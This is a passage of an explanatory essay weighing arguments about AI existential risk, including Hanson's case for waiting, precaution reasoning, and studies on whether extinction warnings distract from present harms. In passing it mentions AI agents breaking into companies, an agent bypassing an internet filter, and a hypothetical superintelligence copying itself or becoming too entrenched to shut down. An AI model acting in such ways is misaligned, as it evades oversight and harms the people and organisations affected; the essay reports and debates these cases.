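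Hanson allowed for one exception. If a dangerous system might appear suddenly and be beyond anyone's influence from the start, people could only act beforehand, and they would have to begin at once because they wouldn't know when it was coming. He thought this unlikely, as in his 2023 argument against a sudden leap. He also worried that after years of early warnings, the public would learn to ignore a later one that mattered.

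Whether to wait for more evidence about a threat depends on how likely an irreversible loss is in the meantime and how large it would be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a threat is real, prevention costs 10, and you will know in ten years whether the threat is real. If you wait and pay only if it is, your expected cost is 2 instead of 10. But suppose that a real threat might reach its irreversible step during those ten years and cause a loss of 1,000. Waiting then has the lower expected cost only if the chance of this happening, given that the threat is real, is below about 4%. For a loss of 10,000, the limit is about 0.4%.

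Hanson's argument for waiting works very well for the drift of values over a thousand years, because the chance that ten more years will be too late is close to zero. It works less well for AI than it did in 2019. He expected then that human-level AI would take at least another century, but the expert forecasts of 2026 imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. He said that people should build up a field of research shortly before they need it, and if that takes a decade or two, they should start now. Some of the problems have also taken the concrete form he was waiting for, since AI agents have broken into real companies.

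People who favour waiting often assume there will be plenty of chances to step in later. The psychologist Steven Pinker responded to the idea of a doomsday computer by saying not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn it off, though he later became more worried. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that a superintelligent system could copy itself to other computers, or become so important to power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. They see more hope in stopping before anyone builds such a system, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to do so. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading AI companies joined.

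The first part of this reply assumes much of what it needs to show. If a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at almost everything, it will naturally find a way round them, but nobody has shown that such a system is coming. The second part is partly out of date. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed an internet filter. So a company can stop when it sees a concrete problem, though it would be harder for rival companies to agree to stop before any of them had seen one.

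"Waiting" can also mean putting off the dangerous action instead of the precaution. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the Space Shuttle's boosters warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, and they argued for a delay. Managers overruled them, and *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board. A delay would have taken some time and money, while the launch was irreversible. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) uses this case to argue that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before people take it seriously.

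Price admits the comparison with AI is imperfect, because the engineers had designed the system they were worried about. They could also name the part that would fail and under what conditions. His principle is a good reason to investigate an unlikely disaster, but it isn't a way to decide how much to give up to prevent one. Anyone who used it that way would also have to pay Pascal's mugger. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but those estimates also vary too much to determine how long a delay would be worthwhile.

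### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument behind such complaints. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
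- It encourages companies to direct public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future systems.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of extinction do. Executives have also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Even if talk of extinction had all four effects, attention to one danger might increase attention to others.

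These examples show that present harms still get attention, but not how much they would have got if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, for example, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. (One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.)

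Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated the dangers. The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This is how the same headlines changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group:

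| Rating of present harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (just short of significance) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The significance labels are adjusted for the number of tests. Only the fall in perceived impact supports the idea of distraction, and it did not replicate in the larger third study. In that study, people also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

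This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It can't show what years of such coverage would do, or whether politicians and funders respond the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, describes the effects on funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

Warnings of extinction may not attract much public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a 2025 message test with 1,063 people, in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. These results can help campaigners choose what to say, but they aren't evidence of how large the risk is.

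The kind of threat partly determines whether spending on existential risk takes money from present needs. A wastewater network built to detect an engineered pandemic could also detect ordinary outbreaks, and better containment of AI agents protects companies that today's agents might break into. Research on how values might change by the year 3000 does much less for anyone alive today, so it competes with present needs for money.
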